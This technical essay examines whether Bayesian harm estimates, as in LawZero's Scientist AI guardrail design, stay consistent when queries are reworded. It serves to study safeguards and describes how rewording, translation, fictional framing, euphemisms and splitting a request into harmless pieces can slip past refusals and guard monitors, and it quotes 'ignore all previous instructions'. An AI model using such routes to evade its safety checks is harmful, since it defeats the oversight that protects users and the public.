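# Coherence of Bayesian harm estimates across paraphrased and logically related queries

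## Refusals that change with wording, and the proposal to estimate harm instead

A harm estimate is a predicted probability that a specified harmful event will follow if an AI system releases an answer or takes an action. Some researchers want to use such estimates to decide what an AI system may do, either instead of or alongside the refusal habits that developers now train into chatbots. Those habits depend partly on phrasing, so a model may decline a request in one wording and answer it in another. Probability theory assigns probabilities to events, however they are described, so an estimator that obeyed the theory would return the same figure for every wording of a request. It is much less clear whether a working estimator would do this, because the proposed estimator is a neural network that takes text as input, and its output could also change with the wording.

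### Trained refusals and guard models

A large language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of human writing. Developers then train it further on examples of good replies, or on people's feedback about its replies, and at this stage they teach it to decline some requests. The resulting habit of declining is a trained refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides the replies used to teach this habit into a short refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale, which explains the refusal. The rationale may be generic, or it may name the requested action and identify what is harmful about it.

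A model can learn to refuse requests without working out what would happen if it answered. It can learn to associate refusal with incidental features of a request. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) examined this in harmless requests that safety-trained models refuse, such as a request for the steps to retrieve documents from an office filing cabinet "legally and securely". Many of these resembled harmful requests from the training data with the harmful part removed. When the experimenters reworded them to look less like the training examples, the models refused them less often, although the consequences of answering had not changed.

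Because refusal is unreliable, companies often add a guard model, a separate classifier that scores a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that a second network, even with its own training data, will make its mistakes on different requests. Its experiments held the intent of harmful requests fixed and varied only how plainly the text stated the harm. Softer wording made the target model more likely to answer, and the monitors tended to pass the same requests that the model answered.

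Translating or reframing a request can also change whether a model refuses it. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), the language of a request or of a retrieved web page changed how often a model's harmless reply was a real refusal rather than a failure to produce anything usable. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models with access to software tools still carry information about harmfulness but turn it into refusal at a different threshold than in ordinary conversation. Placing a request inside a story can also change the outcome. Some of these changes alter the likely consequences of an answer, and a safeguard should respond to those, so the complaint is only about changes that leave the likely consequences the same.

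### A probability of harm and a threshold

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, has proposed basing the decision on estimated harm. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop this approach. Philanthropic backers gave $40 million, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero's design is Scientist AI, a non-agentic system that it would train to predict what is true and not to pursue goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Scientist AI could check other AI systems. It would compute the probability of various harms that could follow from a candidate action, then allow or block the action according to how much risk people will tolerate. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical version.

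The central component in the mathematical version is the Predictor, written Q. It takes a statement y and a context x, and returns Q(y | x), an estimate of the probability that y is true given x. The target for this estimate is the posterior P_n, obtained by taking prior probabilities over statements about the world and updating them by Bayes' rule on n observations. Nobody can calculate P_n exactly for open-ended statements in ordinary language, so a trained network has to approximate it. LawZero's plan includes a training objective that only P_n minimises, and an Explainer that proposes unobserved statements for the Predictor to average over.

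The guardrail is the rule that turns an estimate into a decision. Designers first define a harmful event H in ordinary language. In one of the paper's examples, which concerns a mental-health chatbot, H is the event that some number of initially healthy users suffer severe harm to their mental health. Before the system releases an output, the Predictor estimates the probability of H if the system releases it and if the system abstains. The guardrail withholds the output if releasing it would raise the probability of H by at least a set threshold, α. Comparing release with abstention keeps harm that would have happened anyway from counting against the output. The logic is similar for an AI agent's actions, and LawZero expects Scientist AI's first job to be checking the actions of other companies' models.

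The guardrail measures the increase in log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has about 2.2, and 1% has about −4.6. The scale spreads out the small probabilities that matter for rare disasters. Potash points out in *Latent Coherence* (2026), a test of probability judgments in current language models, that a move from 1% to 2% is as large on this scale as a move from 33% to 50%. A rise from 0.1% to 1% looks negligible because it is less than one percentage point, but in log-odds it equals a rise from 50% to about 91%.

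This choice of scale makes the guardrail sensitive to small risks and, for the same reason, to small disagreements between wordings. Suppose that abstaining leaves H at 1%, that α is 0.5, and that the Predictor estimates H at 2% if the system releases a certain answer. The increase is 0.70, so the guardrail withholds the answer. If a user asks for the same thing in other words and the Predictor estimates H at 1.4%, the increase is only 0.34 and the guardrail releases the answer, even though the two estimates differ by just 0.6 percentage points. Setting α at 0.3 would stop the answer in both wordings but would also block more harmless answers. Bengio and colleagues say that designers should choose α conservatively to allow for estimation error, but how conservative it has to be depends on how much the estimates vary with wording.

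### One event, one probability

Estimating harm is attractive as a response to the wording problem because two sentences that describe the same event in the same context must have the same probability. For example, "the patient died" and "the patient did not survive" must be equally probable. Refusal training has no comparable built-in rule that requests with the same consequences must receive the same reply. With harm estimates, an outsider can sometimes detect an error without knowing whether the harm would have occurred, because two different probabilities for the same event cannot both be right.

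Bengio and colleagues are chiefly worried about AI systems that acquire hidden goals and deceive people, and LawZero did not design Scientist AI mainly to keep refusals consistent across wordings. Their safety theorem concerns predictors that underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries. It does not cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes or adversarial queries. A harm estimate that happens to come out too low for one wording seems to be an honest mistake, so the theorem does not guarantee that estimates stay steady under rewording. That steadiness would have to come from the Predictor's accuracy.

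The accuracy of the estimate could still depend on how a request is worded. The designers write H once and can keep its wording fixed, but the context given to the Predictor typically includes the user's request, so rewording the request changes the network's input. The ideal posterior would be the same for two versions that carried the same information, but the network's approximation might not be. Bengio and colleagues describe a neural network's quick, direct answers as "potentially incoherent and brittle out of distribution", that is, on inputs unlike those in training. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that neural nets "are never going to be perfect". He proposed that the system estimate how far it can trust its own answer and reject questions where the answer is unreliable. That would help with an odd wording if the estimated uncertainty rose along with the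 error, but not if the wording also made the uncertainty estimate too low.

Bengio also remarked in the interview that the small networks now used as monitors, which learn from labelled examples to predict some potential harm, are in a way already predictors. This seems right. A guard model and a harm estimator can use the same kind of network and take the same kind of text, but the guard model is trained to match labels that people or other models attached to pieces of text, while the harm estimator is trained to approximate a posterior probability. The case for expecting more stable verdicts from Scientist AI depends on that difference in target and on how closely training can reach it.

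### Coherence, calibration, accuracy and robustness to wording

A set of probabilities can be good or bad in several ways, and people often run them together.

Coherence is agreement with the axioms of probability. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to 1, and an event cannot be more probable than one it entails. The classical argument for coherence uses bets. Suppose someone prices two tickets at 0.3 each, one that pays 1 if it rains and one that pays 1 if it stays dry. They will sell the pair for 0.6 and then owe 1 whatever the weather. Philosophers and statisticians call such a guaranteed loss a Dutch book. *One Probability, Two Roles* (2026) stresses that coherence does not establish that probabilities are correct or that they match observed frequencies.

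A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that about 30% of the statements to which it gives 0.3 turn out to be true. It is accurate if its probabilities are close to the outcomes in individual cases. One common measure of accuracy is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A predictor is robust to wording if it gives the same probability for equivalent queries, which ask about the same event in the same context but in different words or languages.

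A small invented example shows how the four differ. An AI system receives 100 requests, and answering 30 of them would lead to harm. For each request, a predictor receives the statement "harm will follow" in a plain wording and a roundabout one, along with the negation, "no harm will follow". The table lists five predictors and their squared error on the "harm will follow" statements.

| What the predictor returns | Robust to wording | Coherent | Calibrated | Squared error (0 is perfect) |
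|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to every statement | Yes | No: 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 | Only if one leaves out the negations | 0.21 |
| 0.3 to "harm", 0.7 to "no harm" | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.21 |
| 0.01 to "harm", 0.99 to "no harm" | Yes | Yes | No | 0.29 |
| 0.8 to "harm" and 0.4 to "no harm" for the 30 harmful requests; 0.2 and 0.9 for the rest | Yes | No: sums of 1.2 and 1.1 | No | 0.04 |
| Plain wording: 0.5 to "harm" for 50 requests (25 of them harmful), 0.1 for the other 50 (5 harmful). Roundabout wording: 0.3 for all 100. "No harm" always gets the remainder | No | Within each wording | Yes | 0.17 plain, 0.21 roundabout |

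A predictor that returns 0.3 for every query is completely stable under paraphrase, but it is useless. A predictor that always gives 0.3 for harm and 0.7 for no harm is coherent but equally useless, because it gives dangerous and innocent requests the same estimate, so any threshold blocks all of the answers or none. The most accurate of the five predictors is incoherent, since it gives probabilities that sum to more than 1.

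The last row shows the problem for a guardrail. Suppose a simplified rule withholds an answer when the probability of harm is 0.4 or more. With the plain wording, the rule withholds 50 answers, including 25 of the 30 harmful ones, but with the roundabout wording it withholds none. The predictor is perfectly calibrated in both wordings, so checking only its calibration would not reveal the problem, and neither would checking coherence with a single wording for each request. Strictly speaking, coherence across all the questions at once includes robustness to wording, because two descriptions of the same event must have the same probability, but a test can catch the violation only if it puts both descriptions to the model.

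*JevBench* (2026), a benchmark that checks models against 50 laws of probability and choice, includes a uniform reference that ignores its input, much like the useless constant predictor. This reference scored higher on coherence than all 21 models compared, but its accuracy was at the level of chance. Among actual models, coherence and accuracy may still be correlated. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) asked models for the probability that stock returns would fall in various ranges, and found that the more coherent models were generally more accurate, although the models differed more in coherence than in accuracy. A coherence score is therefore some evidence of quality, but it cannot replace checking estimates against outcomes.

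### No public test of the Predictor

Nobody has publicly tested a trained Scientist AI Predictor for coherence. LawZero's research page includes the original proposal, a non-technical overview of the design and an experiment on whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their own internal activity. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a gift of computing resources from the chipmaker Nvidia for training and evaluating core components of the system. Be Giant reported in November 2026 that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Those products may not settle much about the theory. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the early steps would produce a "scrappy" system that will not meet all the conditions, so the mathematics probably does not apply to it.

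The evidence so far is indirect. Theoretical work on approximate inference addresses how closely a network with limited computation can follow a coherent posterior, but it does not give the size of the error in any particular network. Coherence tests of current language models do measure the error, but in models trained for other purposes. Potash, for instance, tested seven frontier models that had received none of the training LawZero proposes, and a bad score from such models is only weak evidence against a system built to avoid incoherence. Paraphrase and translation tests of refusals and guard models measure how rewording affects current safeguards, most of which were not designed to estimate the probability of an event. Experiments that train models for consistency are closest to the proposal because they also try to remove inconsistency by changing what training rewards, but they use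 other models and tasks.

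## Which changes of wording should leave a harm estimate unchanged

Given the same evidence, an exact Bayesian predictor would assign an event the same probability however the event is described. But when a user rewords a request, the new wording may reveal something new about the user or the request, and the estimate may rightly change. A test of a harm estimator has to separate rewordings that add information from those that don't, or it will count sensible updating as error.

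Suppose a user asks a chatbot which household cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and the chatbot drafts an answer. Let H be the event "someone is seriously injured because this answer was released", and let H10 be the event "ten or more people are seriously injured because this answer was released". H cannot happen if the system abstains, so the guardrail can check P(H) against a fixed limit, here 0.02, instead of comparing release with abstention. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

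### Rules for events in a fixed context

The coherence requirements all follow from three axioms. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1. An event that must happen has probability 1. If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities.

Exactly one of H and "not H" must happen, so their probabilities sum to 1.

One more step shows that equivalent events have equal probabilities. Let H′ be "the release of this answer causes at least one serious injury", which is H in other words. Exactly one of H′ and "not H" must happen, so P(H′) + P(not H) = 1. Since P(H) + P(not H) = 1 as well, P(H′) = P(H).

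Entailing queries need not get equal answers, but the answers must come in the right order. H happens either because ten or more people are injured or because between one and nine are, so

P(H) = P(H10) + P(one to nine injured) ≥ P(H10).

For two events A and B that may overlap, the axioms give bounds:

P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B).

If the user will follow the answer with probability 0.9, and the answer contains a serious mistake with probability 0.3, then the probability of both is between 0.2 and 0.3. For rare events the lower bound falls below 0 and rules nothing out, so most useful checks on harm estimates use the upper bound.

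Real paraphrases are rarely exact. "Seriously injured" and "taken to hospital" overlap heavily, but some people go to hospital with minor injuries. The probability axioms still limit how far the estimates for two such events, A and B, may differ, because P(A) − P(B) = P(A and not B) − P(B and not A). The difference can therefore be no larger than the probability that exactly one of the events happens. If a predictor gives 0.03 for one phrase and 0.01 for the other, the difference in meaning can justify the gap only if the predictor also gives a probability of at least 0.02 that exactly one of the events happens.

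These derivations assume that probabilities attach to events, but a computer receives sentences, which must first be matched to events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists several versions of the second axiom, the weakest of which covers only the truths of propositional logic, such as "H or not H". "If ten people are injured, someone is injured" is true because of what the words mean, so a predictor could give it a probability below 1 and still satisfy that version. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) develops a formal theory of choice whose basic objects are descriptions, so a decision maker need not treat "90 of 100 patients live" and "10 of 100 patients die" as equivalent. People often don't. In a medical example that the paper borrows, 18% preferred radiation therapy when they saw survival figures and 44% when they saw the equivalent mortality figures.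 Scientist AI's formalism also starts with a separate variable for each statement, so its Predictor would have to learn which statements are equivalent.

### De Finetti's theorem

In *La prévision*, Bruno de Finetti (1937) treated a person's probabilities as prices for bets. He proved that the probabilities stated for any finite collection of events are coherent if and only if there is no Dutch book, a combination of bets at those prices that guarantees a loss.

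Suppose a predictor violates the ordering rule by giving H a probability of 0.02 and H10 a probability of 0.03. It should then be willing to buy a ticket for 0.03 that pays 1 if H10 happens, and to sell a ticket for 0.02 that pays 1 if H happens.

| Outcome | Ticket on H10, bought | Ticket on H, sold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody injured | −0.03 | +0.02 | −0.01 |
| One to nine injured | −0.03 | −0.98 | −1.01 |
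| Ten or more injured | +0.97 | −0.98 | −0.01 |

Current models can give probabilities that don't add up. *Dutch Books for Language Models* includes a case in which a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two adjoining ranges of a stock's return, which sum to 0.7833, but gave 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. Suppose a ticket on a range pays 1 if the return falls in that range, and is priced at the model's probability. Someone who bought a third of a ticket on each part and sold a third of a ticket on the whole would gain about 0.011 whatever the stock did. A linear program can find the largest such guaranteed profit, which measures how incoherent the probabilities are.

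A guardrail does not place bets, and philosophers have doubted that the threat of a sure loss proves much even about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews the objections, including that an incoherent person can decline to bet, and that they might get lucky, because the same prices that guarantee a loss on one side of the bets guarantee a gain on the other. Many defenders now read the argument as exposing an inconsistency in how a person evaluates options. They find this reading in the work of Frank Ramsey, who had the idea in the 1920s and wrote that the choices of a person who broke the laws of probability would depend "on the precise form in which the options were offered him".

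That closely resembles the complaint about trained refusals. The betting argument also fits a public chatbot better than it fits most people. According to the encyclopedia, incoherent prices are a liability for someone who must post them and let an opponent pick the side of each bet. A guardrail is in a similar position because it must return a verdict on every request, and a hostile user picks the wording. Withholding more answers can protect against such users, but honest users then lose those answers too.

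### When the parts disagree with the whole

An exact predictor must also agree with itself when someone breaks a question into parts. Let M be the event that the user is malicious. The law of total probability gives

P(H) = P(M) × P(H | M) + P(not M) × P(H | not M).

Here P(H | M) is the probability of H given M. Suppose the predictor returns 0.01 for P(M), 0.5 for P(H | M) and 0.005 for P(H | not M). Then

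P(H) = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.00995,

or about 0.01. If the predictor returns 0.03 when asked for P(H) directly, the guardrail refuses on the direct answer and releases on the composed one. The two answers differ by 1.12 in log-odds. Such a gap, between a direct answer and the answer implied by a model's own partial answers, is a residual.

The disagreement exposes the predictor to a Dutch book. Going by its partial answers, the predictor prices a ticket that pays 1 if "H and M" happens at 0.005, and the same ticket on "H and not M" at 0.00495. A trader can buy both from the predictor for 0.00995 and sell it a ticket on H for 0.03. If H happens, exactly one of the trader's tickets pays 1, which covers what the trader owes on H. If H does not happen, no ticket pays. The predictor loses about 0.02 either way.

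The residual does not show which number is wrong. The direct estimate of 0.03 would be right if about 5% of the people who ask this were malicious instead of 1%, or if the risk from benign users were 0.025 instead of 0.005, perhaps because many of them misread the answer. Or the component estimates may be right and the direct estimate too high. Checking only that P(H) lies between P(H | not M) and P(H | M), as it must, would have missed the problem, because 0.03 is between 0.005 and 0.5.

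An exact predictor would get the same total however the possibilities were divided. For example, the benign users could be split into careful ones, who make up 90% of all users and carry a risk of 0.002, and careless ones, who make up 9% and carry a risk of 0.035. Their contributions are 0.0018 and 0.00315, which again add up to 0.00495. A working system that reasons through intermediate statements has to choose some division, and if its estimates are incoherent, its verdict can depend on which one it chooses.

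### The event and the context

A query to the Predictor has two parts, a statement and a context, and the ordering rule applies only to the statement. "Someone is injured and the user is a teacher" cannot be more probable than "someone is injured". But adding to the context that the user is a teacher may raise or lower P(H). It probably goes down if the teacher is preparing a safety poster, and it may go up if thirty pupils are about to try the experiment.

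The probability axioms require the current harm estimate to equal the average of the estimates the predictor would give after learning each possible further detail, weighted by how probable each detail is. They do not require a longer, more detailed request to receive a lower estimate than a short one, or a higher one, and a tester who assumes either will report violations that are not there. Suppose that P(H) is 0.01 before the predictor knows whether the user gives a reason for asking, and that half of such users give one. If a stated reason lowers the estimate to 0.004, the absence of a reason must raise it to 0.016. A predictor whose estimate fell after every possible continuation of a conversation would be incoherent, even if each step looked sensible on its own.

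If a tester asks about H in twenty wordings and holds the context fixed, any spread in the answers is an error, except for what small differences in meaning explain. If the tester rewords the user's request instead, a change in the estimate is harder to interpret, because the request is evidence the predictor can learn from.

### When the choice of words is evidence

Psychologists have argued for decades over a similar question, whether rewording a choice should change what people choose. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. People tended to choose the certain option when it read "200 people will be saved", and to gamble when the same option read "400 people will die". Tversky and Kahneman held that any rational theory of choice must treat equivalent descriptions the same way.

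Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, replied that logical equivalence is not enough. Two descriptions must also be information equivalent, so that a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. Their survey *Framing Effects* gives the example of a research team. Speakers are more likely to mention the success rate of a team that generally impresses them and the failure rate of one that does not, so a listener who hears the success rate learns something about the speaker's view of the team, even if the figures are the same. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar explanation of why people rate ground beef more highly as "75% lean" than as "25% fat". Listeners may infer from "75% lean" that beef is usually less lean. Sher and McKenzie leave open whether such inferences account for the disease experiment.

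A user's choice of wording may carry information about the user that affects a harm estimate, but a tester's choice of paraphrase by coin toss carries none. A predictor that receives only the text cannot distinguish the two cases, so a paraphrase test on requests should either state in the context that the wording was chosen by coin toss or allow for a small legitimate effect on the estimate.

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, shows how a language model could learn to give too much weight to clues such as writing style. In the example, two equally prolific authors write the training text. One always asserts a claim and the other always denies it. The first writes 70% of their text in a formal style and 30% in a casual one, and the second does the reverse. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.7 in a formal context and 0.3 in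 a casual one. If the model traded at those prices, anyone could buy a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true for 0.3, sell it back for 0.7 and keep 0.4 whether or not the claim is true. Dragonevskiy accepts that style is evidence about the author in the training text, but a person querying the model chooses the style freely, and that choice has no bearing on the claim.

This seems right for a claim about chemistry. Whether two cleaning products give off a toxic gas does not depend on who asks or in what language. It is only partly right for H, because the user's intentions and circumstances help determine whether anyone gets hurt. So translating the request should not change the part of the estimate that concerns chemistry. The rest should usually change very little, and only to the extent that the language reveals something about the user, such as which products the local shops sell or who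 will be able to read the reply.

### How far a claim should move the estimate

Bayes' rule determines how much any clue of this kind should count. The odds that the user is malicious after the clue are the odds before it, multiplied by a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(clue | malicious) / P(clue | benign).

In the example, the odds start at 1 to 99. Suppose the user adds a line about themselves, and assume for now that it affects P(H) only by changing P(M). Then P(H) = 0.005 + 0.495 × P(M), which gives the following results.

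| What the user adds | Benign users who add it | Malicious users who add it | Likelihood ratio | P(M) | P(H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's for a novel", equally common in both groups | 20% | 20% | 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| "It's for a novel", somewhat rarer among malicious users | 20% | 15% | 0.75 | 0.0075 | 0.0087 |
| "It's for a novel", after malicious users learn that it works | 20% | 30% | 1.5 | 0.0149 | 0.0124 |
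| A professional credential that the operator has checked | 20% | 0.2% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0050 |

A user's statement that they are writing a novel should barely change the estimate, because malicious users can type it as easily as benign ones and the likelihood ratio stays near 1. If the statement becomes known for getting answers out of the system, malicious users will type it more often, and the estimate should then rise. The estimate should rise for the same reason when a query is in a language in which a safeguard is reputed to be lenient. A checked credential should lower the estimate because few malicious users can produce one. It removes nearly all of the risk from malice and leaves the 0.005 that comes from ordinary accidents.

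The table holds only if the predictor treats the line as something the user said. If it treated "it's for a novel" as an established fact, a lie would affect its estimate as much as the truth. Bengio and colleagues plan to prevent this by recording most sources in the training data in the form "this person claimed x", with the source and date attached, and reserving plain factual statements for direct measurements, proofs and the like.

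A fictional frame can also change what the user is asking for. A scene in which a character faints after cleaning a bathroom may never name the products. Such an answer is less dangerous, and in the example P(H | M) falls well below 0.5. But if the character recites the full list, a reader can use it as easily as a list outside a story, so P(H | M) should stay about where it was. The guardrail judges a particular answer, so its estimate can depend on what the scene contains. A large fall in the estimate is legitimate when the answer has lost its dangerous content. If only the story around that content is new, the estimate should fall no more than a likelihood ratio near 1 allows.

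### Coherent estimates can still release too much

Coherent estimates can still be inaccurate. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that even the exact posterior P_n can be wrong if the data are too few or the model's assumptions are wrong. Suppose that 10% of the people who ask about cleaning products are malicious, but the evidence available to the predictor supports only 1%. The true risk is then about 0.055, but the predictor returns 0.01 for every wording in every language. Paraphrase tests cannot detect this error because they only check whether the estimates agree, and attackers can benefit from it without rephrasing their queries.

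Risk can also build up over many answers. If the system releases 100 answers and each has an independent 0.01 probability of causing a serious injury, every answer passes the 0.02 limit, but the probability of at least one injury is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 0.63. These estimates are consistent because they are probabilities of different events. A coherent predictor would return 0.63 if queried about the probability that at least one of the 100 answers injures someone, but a per-query guardrail only checks the probability for each answer separately.

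Within a single conversation, a user may split one dangerous request into ten harmless-looking ones, and comparing single queries will miss this kind of rewording. Suppose the guardrail blocks any answer that raises the log-odds of some lasting harm by 0.5 or more, and each of ten answers raises them by 0.4. In the simplest case, each answer adds to the risk left by the previous one, so the log-odds rise by 4 in total. This raises a probability of 0.1% to about 5.2% without the guardrail blocking any answer. Giving the Predictor the conversation history as context, which the design allows, would make each estimate more accurate, but the guardrail would still apply its threshold to each answer separately.

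Bengio and colleagues recognise that many acceptable releases could combine into a larger effect, and they distinguish the per-query threshold α from a second limit, A_safe, on the extra risk from the whole deployment. Their safety argument also assumes that the ideal guarded system stays within A_safe, and someone would have to check this assumption for each harm and each deployment. For a deployment of limited length, they suggest dividing A_safe among the releases, either with a fixed threshold for each or with a running budget. This could be very restrictive. To guarantee that the total probability of injury stays below 0.02 over 100 answers, without assuming that the risks are independent, a fixed threshold would have to be 0.0002 per answer. The answer about cleaning products would exceed that threshold even if every user were benign.

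## How the Scientist AI design tries to keep its estimates consistent

Bengio and colleagues expect consistency to come mainly from the training target, the posterior P_n. Because P_n is a single probability distribution, its answers to different questions are consistent with each other, and a Predictor that matched it exactly would be coherent too. But they write that in practice the Predictor "will never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution". The rest of the design is meant to bring the Predictor close to the posterior and to limit the harm that the remaining errors can do.

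### From raw text to an estimate

The first stage, contextualisation, sorts the training data into factual statements and attributed claims. For example, the training data would record only that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. Whether it does would remain an open question, which the Predictor answers from all the data together.

This separates whether people say something from whether it is true, a distinction that training on raw text blurs. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives this as a reason to expect familiar jailbreaks (wordings that get round a safeguard) to work less well. If a user types "ignore all previous instructions", the system records that somebody wrote those words, and nothing in its training rewards it for obeying them. LawZero adds that this needs more study.

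Contextualisation does not guarantee that two descriptions of one event will get the same estimate, and it could even introduce a difference. Bengio and colleagues specify what sorting statements into facts and claims must achieve, but they give no finished algorithm. If a program labelled one report of a measurement as fact and a reworded version as a claim, the Predictor would learn from a distinction that exists only in the wording.

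In the second stage, training moves the Predictor towards P_n by minimising an objective, J. J must be zero if Q(y | x) equals P_n(y | x) for every permitted query, and positive otherwise. An incoherent set of answers cannot match P_n everywhere, so it leaves J above zero. J is a weighted average of losses on individual queries, in which questions about harm must carry at least a fixed share of the weight. An average can be small while the error on one rare wording is large, so a low J makes widespread inconsistency unlikely but does not rule out isolated cases.

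The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, so it cannot look up how it answered a paraphrase a minute earlier. Its consistency has to come from training or from extra computation on the query at hand, and the Explainer supplies the extra computation. For the question about dangerous cleaning products, the Explainer might propose the statement M, that the user is malicious. The Predictor estimates the probability of M, and the system draws a truth value for M with that probability. The Predictor then estimates the probability of the injury, H, with M fixed at the value drawn. The system repeats this K times and averages:

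Q(H | x) ≈ (1/K) × [Q(H | x, z₁) + … + Q(H | x, z_K)],

where z₁ to z_K are the draws. In a real case each draw would cover several statements. The average approximates the law of total probability by sampling.

This should make answers more consistent, because differently worded questions can lead to the same intermediate statements. Bengio and colleagues also argue that it makes a false answer harder to sustain, because a plausible-looking rationale that does not support its conclusion must violate the consistency constraints among its own probabilities, which J penalises. But the Explainer chooses statements based on the text of the query, so rewording the query can change which statements it chooses. Every term in the average is also a direct answer from the network, and Bengio and colleagues accept that direct answers may be incoherent on unfamiliar inputs. They describe the Explainer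 as a way to save computation, not as an independent source of truth.

Sampling also adds scatter to the estimates, especially for rare harms. In the earlier example, P(M) was 0.01, P(H | M) was 0.5 and P(H | not M) was 0.005. With 100 draws, M has a 37% chance of never being drawn as true, which gives an estimate of 0.005, and an 18% chance of being drawn as true exactly twice, which gives 0.0149. These two estimates are for the same question but differ by 1.1 in log-odds. More draws would reduce the scatter. For a single statement, the system could avoid it by weighting the estimate under each truth value by that value's probability, but 20 intermediate statements have more than a million combinations of truth values.

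The design also allows questions about P_n(H | x), the ideal harm estimate that the Predictor tries to match. The statement "P_n(H | x) is below 0.02" is either true or false, because the prior and the data determine P_n, so the Predictor can assign it a probability. A designer could therefore withhold an answer when the Predictor's harm estimate is below 0.02 but it gives only a 60% probability, for example, that the ideal estimate is also below 0.02.

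### The guardrail rule in detail

The third stage is the guardrail's comparison of release with abstention. If q is the probability that the system would release in answer to a query, and c is the context, the guardrail computes

Δ = logit Q(H | c, do(release q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(abstain)),

replaces a negative result with 0, and withholds q if Δ is at least α. The "do" marks an intervention: the Predictor estimates what would happen if someone simply set the output, whatever the usual reasons for releasing or withholding it.

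In LawZero's example, a user submits the statement that a certain procedure will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor assigns this a 55% probability, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing the figure would lead to a designated harm. The system then returns "noprediction" instead of a number. If abstaining left the chance of harm at, say, 1%, Δ would be about 3.7.

Δ is the difference between two log-odds that share the context c, so a wording that shifts both by the same amount leaves Δ unchanged. If a piece of slang lowered each of them by 0.6, for example, the verdict would stay the same. But the shifts are not guaranteed to be equal. A wording that disguised how an answer would be used might lower the estimate for release and leave the estimate for abstention unchanged.

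Bengio and colleagues also clip probabilities before taking log-odds, treating any value below a small number ε as ε. This keeps the log-odds finite and removes disagreements between wordings when every estimate is below ε, but it hides real increases in that range. With ε at 0.0001, a fiftyfold rise from 0.000001 to 0.00005 gives a Δ of 0.

Publishing an estimate can change the outcome it predicts, as when a forecast that a bank will fail starts a run on the bank. In such cases, the design requires the released figure to match the Predictor's estimate of the outcome given that the figure is released. Both 2% and 80% might meet this condition for the same bank, and the surrounding code would then choose between them by explicit, audited criteria, such as the lower predicted harm. If two wordings of the question led to different choices, a tester would see a large disagreement, but the Predictor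 would not be incoherent, because each figure estimates the chance of failure after a different announcement.

### A separate variable for every sentence

The mathematics behind P_n starts with a countable set of statements. Each statement s is a string of text with its own Boolean variable, which equals 1 if s is true and 0 if it is false. A larger formal language adds every combination of these statements built with "not" and "and". A possible world is an assignment of values to all the variables, subject to the equations of any causal model that holds in that world. The probability of a sentence in the formal language is the total probability of the worlds in which it is true.

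The formal "not" and "and" work the same way in every world, so P_n obeys the probability rules for negations and conjunctions automatically.

The formalism does not protect synonymous sentences in this way. "The patient died" and "the patient did not survive" are different strings, so each has its own variable, and the "not" in the second is an English word inside the string, not the formal operator. The formalism itself allows worlds in which one sentence is true and the other false. A causal model can exclude those worlds by linking the variables, but the prior gives some weight to every causal model, including those without the link. Bengio and colleagues note that they do not handle logical constraints natively. For instance, the formalism does not distinguish a model in which an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds from one in which the pounds determine the kilograms.

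So even the exact posterior can give different probabilities to sentences that people regard as equivalent, without breaking any axiom. Suppose that the posterior gives 99% of its weight to models that treat two sentences as equivalent. In the other 1%, the second sentence means something unrelated that has a probability of 0.5. If the first sentence has a probability of 0.001 in every model, the second has

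0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599,

which is six times as high, a gap of 1.8 in log-odds. More computation would not close this gap, because it belongs to the target. Closing it takes more evidence that the two sentences mean the same thing. An exact Bayesian predictor treats two descriptions alike only to the extent that its data have settled that they describe one event.

### Semantic anchoring

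The Scientist AI design tries to keep its estimates consistent through semantic anchoring. The Predictor would learn what a factual statement means from all the observations the statement helps to explain, including paraphrases, translations, measurements, entailments and contradictions by many authors in many languages. Whenever the data contain someone's claim that x, the Explainer must include "x is true" among its intermediate statements. Training therefore adjusts the probability of x itself, even in fields where the data consist almost entirely of people's claims.

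The argument relies on compression. Suppose an English safety leaflet, a French poison-control page and a set of hospital measurements all concern chlorine gas. If the English and French sentences express one fact, that fact explains all three records. A model that treats the French sentence as a separate fact needs extra description to explain why French authors assert it in the same circumstances in which English authors assert theirs. A model's prior probability falls exponentially with the length of its description. If each extra bit halves that probability, a model that takes 10 more bits starts out 1,024 times less probable.

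This argument is persuasive for common sentences about well-documented facts. It is weaker for a newly coined euphemism, a private code or a language with few written records, because fewer observations connect such wordings to the rest of the data. People who want to get around a safeguard have good reason to use these wordings.

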